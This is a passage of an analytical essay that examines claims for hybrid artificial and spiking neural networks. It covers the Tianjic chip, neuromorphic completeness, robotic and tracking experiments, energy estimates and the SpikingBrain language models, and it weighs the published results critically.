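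Tianjic uses a tight mixture to get around one of its limits. A spiking unit with more than 256 inputs doesn't fit in one core, so several cores each compute part of its sum. Sending these partial sums as spikes would lose most of their precision, so the cores send them as numbers to another core, which adds them up and fires. *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* presents this as a hybrid network. The solution is clever, but the numbers only help an SNN run properly on this chip, and no separate ANN contributes abilities of its own.

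Liu and colleagues compare ANNs and SNNs to the two types of semiconductor in a transistor. Neither type can act as a transistor alone, so the comparison best fits tight coupling. Zhao and colleagues use weak coupling in all three of their demonstrations and acknowledge that the networks "do not fully exploit features from each other". A weakly coupled hybrid differs from the bicycle mainly because its networks share one task and can be trained together.

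Liu and colleagues see two differences between hybrids and the similar mixture-of-experts models. Hybrids combine networks that use different signals, and their designers have more choices, including what the networks exchange, how they connect and whether they cooperate or compete. In Spike-GAN, a competitive design, an SNN generates patterns of spikes and an ANN evaluates them, which trains the SNN to make more realistic patterns. But having to convert signals is a disadvantage that some benefit has to offset. Designers can also arrange several ANNs in all these ways, and the original design behind Spike-GAN used two ANNs.

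### What a hybrid can compute

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *A system hierarchy for brain-inspired computing*, which Shi co-authored, propose a standard for what brain-inspired computers should be able to compute. They call a system neuromorphic complete if, for any computable function f and any allowed error ε, it can achieve a function F such that:

‖F(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every valid input x

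A computable function is one that a computer program could work out with enough time and memory. Neuromorphic completeness requires only that a system's answer be close enough to the right one, whatever the method, while the older standard, Turing completeness, requires the system to be able to carry out any program step by step.

An ANN with one layer of units between input and output isn't Turing-complete, because it can't repeat steps. But it can store the relation between a program's inputs and outputs in its weights, so Zhang and colleagues count it as neuromorphic complete. The definition also allows an error of zero, which such a network can generally reach only for a finite list of inputs. They also count Tianjic and ordinary graphics processors as neuromorphic complete.

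The standard was meant to help with software. If a chip has no instruction for an exponential, for instance, the program that translates software for the chip can approximate the exponential with a small network and compute the rest exactly, or approximate the whole calculation with one larger network. Youhui Zhang, Peng Qu and Weimin Zheng (2021), in *Towards "general purpose" brain-inspired computing system*, say the concept helps people judge what a system can do and whether hardware and software are compatible.

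As part of the same theory, Zhang and colleagues prove that hardware is complete if it can calculate a weighted sum and a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A plain ANN unit does both, and they add that chips for leaky integrate-and-fire units can too. If ANNs and SNNs can each approximate every computable function, a hybrid can't compute anything beyond what they can. The centre's statement that either kind alone is "insufficient" for exploring AGI therefore can't be about what the networks can compute, unless general intelligence isn't computable. In that case, a hybrid on a digital chip would fail too.

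Any advantage of a hybrid must lie in efficiency or ease of learning, and completeness guarantees neither. A network may need far more units than any chip has to memorise a function, and the right weights may exist but be impossible to find with any training method. A hybrid might reach the same result with fewer units, less energy or fewer examples. Liu and colleagues say there is still little theory about how well hybrids generalise from their training data, so for now the case for such an advantage depends on experiments.

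## What the experiments show

In their 2024 review, Liu and colleagues compare hybrids to a semiconductor junction. Each type of silicon alone conducts electricity in both directions, but at a p–n junction, where the two types meet, current passes easily in one direction only. If the comparison holds, an ANN joined to an SNN should do something that neither can do alone. Liu and colleagues also make the more modest claim that hybrids balance accuracy, speed and energy better than either network. They cite the 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues for both claims, and they expect an effect of "1 + 1 > 2" only in certain scenarios.

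### The bicycle

The team had already shown its self-driving bicycle in 2019. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A hybrid and scalable brain-inspired robotic platform*, describe a version with four networks on one Tianjic chip:

| Network | Kind | Job | Cores | Power (milliwatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | ANN | Finds people and obstacles | 108 | 198.2 |
| Voice | SNN | Recognises spoken commands | 13 | 23.3 |
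| State machine | SNN | Decides what to do next | 5 | 8.8 |
| Motion | ANN | Balances and steers | 4 | 7.1 |

For the vision network, the team filmed about an hour of video and used a larger, already trained ANN to mark the people and obstacles in some 10,000 frames. The voice network learned six commands by spatio-temporal backpropagation and reached 90.5% accuracy on the chip. The motion network learned by imitation, and the state machine learned from labelled examples which of its six states should come next.

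To make the bicycle avoid obstacles as well as follow people, the team trained the vision network on obstacles and added a state for avoiding them. Shi's definition of AGI requires a system to transfer ability between tasks, but nothing the voice network has learned can help the bicycle balance. The bicycle has several narrow skills on one chip, as does a phone that transcribes speech and recognises its owner's face.

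Spikes play a small part in the bicycle. The two spiking networks used about 14% of the power in the table, so even if replacing them with ANNs had doubled that power, the total would have risen by only about 14%. In the state machine, pulses have to accumulate before the bicycle changes state, so a single false detection doesn't make it swerve, but a simple counter would do the same. Zou and colleagues prefer a network because it can learn new transitions from examples, but an ANN could learn them too.

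Synced reported that the Tianjic chip had 1.6 to 100 times the throughput of a graphics processor and 12 to 10,000 times the power efficiency. But a comparison between chips can't show whether combining artificial and spiking networks helps. The same applies to the team's comparison of its 2022 chip, TianjicX, with Nvidia's Jetson TX2. TianjicX can divide its cores among tasks over time as well as space. The Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots, dates from 2017 and has since had much faster successors.

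### Tracking a moving object

The tracker in the 2022 paper has to keep a box around a moving object. It receives ordinary camera frames and signals from an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. An ANN extracts features from a frame. Until the ANN has processed another frame, an SNN uses the event signals to estimate how those features have changed, and a trained hybrid unit adds this estimated change to the ANN's last result. The SNN is trained to match the actual change in the ANN's features, so it learns a quick approximation of what the ANN would have found.

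Zhao and colleagues ran all three kinds of tracker on Tianjic chips:

| | ANN | SNN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 546 | 6,614 | 5,952 |
| Energy per inference (microjoules) | 272 | 106 | 129 |
| Multiplications (millions) | 3,580 | 44.5 | 372 |
| Additions (millions) | 3,600 | 377 | 707 |

The hybrid's multiplication and addition counts are almost exactly the SNN's plus one-eleventh of the ANN's. This is consistent with running the SNN every time and the ANN about one time in eleven.

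The team measured accuracy by how much the tracker's box overlapped the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The ANN scored 0.85 when the test ignored delays. In real time, the object keeps moving while the network calculates, and the ANN's score fell to 0.33. The hybrid scored 0.68. The hybrid is slower than the SNN and less accurate than an ANN with no delay, but about twice as accurate as the ANN under realistic conditions. This supports the review's claim about balance. The result doesn't show a new ability of the kind the p–n junction analogy suggests, because all three systems can track objects.

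It also isn't clear that the compromise needs spikes. The hybrid uses an event camera as well as ordinary frames, whereas the pure ANN uses only the frames. A small, fast ANN could replace the SNN in estimating changes from the event signals, and testing the hybrid against that design would show what the spikes contribute. A faster chip would also narrow the gap, because the pure ANN lost its accuracy through delay.

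### Learning forty tasks in a row

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a hybrid can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They took handwritten digits recorded with an event camera and made each task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed pattern. An SNN learned 40 of these tasks one after another, while an ANN adjusted the SNN's thresholds so that similar tasks shared units and dissimilar tasks used different ones.

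An unsupervised SNN soon lost its accuracy on old tasks, while the hybrid's accuracy stayed nearly constant. Liu and colleagues report that after all 40 tasks, the hybrid's mean accuracy was about 50% higher than the single SNN's. The hybrid also did better than SNNs that used several established methods for preventing forgetting.

However, the supervising ANN had a lot of help that a household robot would rarely get. The team trained it beforehand on 680 tasks, including 20 of the 40 in the test, and the other 20 belonged to the same ten groups of similar tasks. During this training, the team also gave it the similarity between tasks, which they could calculate because they had made the scrambling patterns themselves. Zhao and colleagues call measuring similarity in general "an open problem". The ANN also averages its signals over all the examples of a task before it sets the thresholds,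 so someone has to sort the examples by task.

Still, this experiment has the control that the tracker lacks. The team built two other systems with a similar supervisory design, one with only ANN parts and the other with only SNN parts, and the hybrid was more accurate than both. This is the paper's best evidence that a hybrid can outperform either type of network alone, but it comes from four runs on scrambled digits, and the size of the difference appears only in a chart. The result also falls short of the semiconductor analogy, because the other two systems could do the task, though less accurately.

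### Answering questions about collisions

CLEVRER is a collection of short videos in which simple objects move and collide. It comes with descriptive questions about what happened, explanatory questions about why, predictive questions about what comes next, and counterfactual questions about what would have happened if, for example, one object had been missing.

In the team's hybrid, ANNs detect the objects, predict their motion and translate each question into a series of instructions from a set the team wrote by hand. An SNN, whose units represent concepts such as "red", "cube" and "collision", then works out the answer. To select the red objects, for instance, the system sends pulses at the same time to the unit for "red" and to a unit that inhibits objects. This silences every object that isn't red.

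Three systems without spikes are useful to compare with the hybrid. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) introduced Aloe, a transformer that receives the objects in the video and the words of the question. Its only training labels are the correct answers. *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (2021) introduced VRDP, which fits a physics simulation to each video. The third and oldest system, NS-DR, uses ANNs similar to the hybrid's, but an ordinary logic program works out the answer.

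All but the descriptive questions have several options. Under strict scoring, a system gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly, while lenient scoring gives credit for each option. The table gives percentages, with the strict score first where there are two, and uses the best version of VRDP:

| Question type | Hybrid | NS-DR | Aloe | VRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 91.65 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
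| Explanatory | 95.27 | 79.6 / 87.6 | 96.0 / 98.5 | 91.9 / 96.3 |
| Predictive | 85.96 | 68.7 / 82.9 | 87.5 / 93.5 | 91.4 / 95.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78.81 | 42.2 / 74.1 | 75.6 / 91.4 | 84.3 / 94.8 |

Zhao and colleagues give one score for each question type and don't say in their text whether the scoring was lenient or strict. Lenient scoring seems more likely because the hybrid predicts motion much as NS-DR does, and its predictive and counterfactual scores are three to five points above NS-DR's lenient scores but 17 and 37 points above the strict ones. If the scores are lenient, the hybrid is behind Aloe and VRDP on all four types. If they are strict, it beats Aloe on counterfactual questions and VRDP on explanatory ones. Either way, a transformer without spikes or handwritten instructions had done as well or better about eighteen months earlier.

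The hybrid's accuracy did fall less than NS-DR's when the team made the collision detector report collisions that hadn't happened. NS-DR often returned no answer. The team attributes the hybrid's advantage to the prior knowledge in its network of concepts, which leaves few possible answers, though a programmer could build the same knowledge into an ordinary program. The hybrid's calculation time also hardly grew with the number of objects, because its units work in parallel.

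### Energy

How much energy spikes save depends heavily on what one measures. In the tracker, the hybrid needed about a tenth of the ANN's multiplications but nearly half its energy per inference. It also ran eleven times as fast, so at full speed it drew about five times as much power as the ANN. Zou and colleagues report that a single Tianjic core uses 5.56 milliwatts in SNN mode, only 11% less than the 6.27 milliwatts it uses in ANN mode.

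Estimates that count only arithmetic give much larger energy savings. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes one for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' large spiking language model. A number passed between the model's units becomes 1.13 pulses on average, and each pulse triggers an addition that uses about 0.03 picojoules, for a total of about 0.034 picojoules. An ordinary multiplication and addition uses 0.23 picojoules with 8-bit numbers and 1.5 with 16-bit ones. By this count, the pulses use 85% less energy than the 8-bit operation and 98% less than the 16-bit one.

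The count leaves out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory. A spiking chip can skip this step only when a unit sends no spikes, as with 18.4% of the units in the model. If an 8-bit chip used half its energy for arithmetic and half for memory, spikes would save 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 18.4%, or about 52%. If memory took nine-tenths of the energy, the saving would fall to about 25%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates rest on "idealized assumptions" about the hardware. Storing weights next to the circuits that use them reduces the energy needed to fetch them, but Tianjic does this for ANNs too.

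*SpikingBrain2.0*, a later paper from the same group (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), reports that a simulated circuit used 46.5% to 48.1% less power than an 8-bit design. This saving is substantial but well below 85%. The energy saved per answer also depends on how long the calculation takes, because power is energy per second and the circuit takes in each number one bit at a time.

Hybrids may save energy by reducing the number of pulses. Liu and colleagues describe a network in which an ANN directs an SNN's attention to the most informative parts of its input, which cuts firing rates by up to half compared with the SNN alone. The hybrid uses less energy overall only if this saving exceeds the energy needed to run the ANN.

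### Large spiking models

The networks in the 2022 experiments are tiny. Judging by its layer sizes, the SNN that learned the 40 tasks has fewer than 400,000 connections. SpikingBrain has versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, so it is a much better test of whether spiking networks can work at scale. Shi's co-author Guoqi Li supervised SpikingBrain with Bo Xu.

SpikingBrain's developers call it a hybrid because it mixes different ways for a language model to relate words to earlier words, which is not what Shi means by the term. A standard transformer compares each word with all the words before it, which becomes very slow for long texts. SpikingBrain does much of this work with two faster methods. One compares each word only with recent words, and the other keeps a running summary of the text. With an input of a million tokens (words or parts of words), the smaller version of SpikingBrain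 began its answer 26.5 times sooner than the ordinary model it was built from. The two methods produced this gain on standard graphics processors, and spikes did not contribute to it.

The spikes also differ from those of a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. SpikingBrain's units produce whole numbers, which a suitable chip can turn into pulses. In one scheme the number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes a pulse, a gap and a pulse. The developers removed the leak because changes over time made large models harder to train. But memory of recent input is one of the main strengths that Liu and colleagues attribute to SNNs, and without it the pulses are mostly a lower-energy way to encode an ANN's numbers. SpikingBrain therefore tests whether spikes can save energy in a large model, but does not show whether an ANN and an SNN can achieve more together.

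Both versions started from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open model, and were trained on about 150 billion more tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller version scored 65.8 and Qwen2.5 scored 74.2. In a separate run, the larger version scored 73.6 and Qwen2.5 scored 75.3. These scores are for models without spikes. Switching to spikes and 8-bit weights lowered the average over seven tests by another 1.2 points for the smaller version and 1.7 for the larger.

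SpikingBrain2.0, from April 2026, has 5 billion weights and started from Qwen3-4B. Its training took little computing, but it lost much more ability in difficult mathematics than in general knowledge:

| Test | SpikingBrain2.0 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0 | 89.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 52.3 | 72.3 |
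| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 33.3 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

The AIME scores are for versions of both models trained to reason step by step. Pan and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because their training data lacked equally hard problems. Further training with a Qwen3 model as the teacher raised the two scores to 46.7 and 43.3. Spikes explain very little of the gap, since they lowered accuracy by only 0.69%. The power savings from spikes depend on chips that are not yet widely available.
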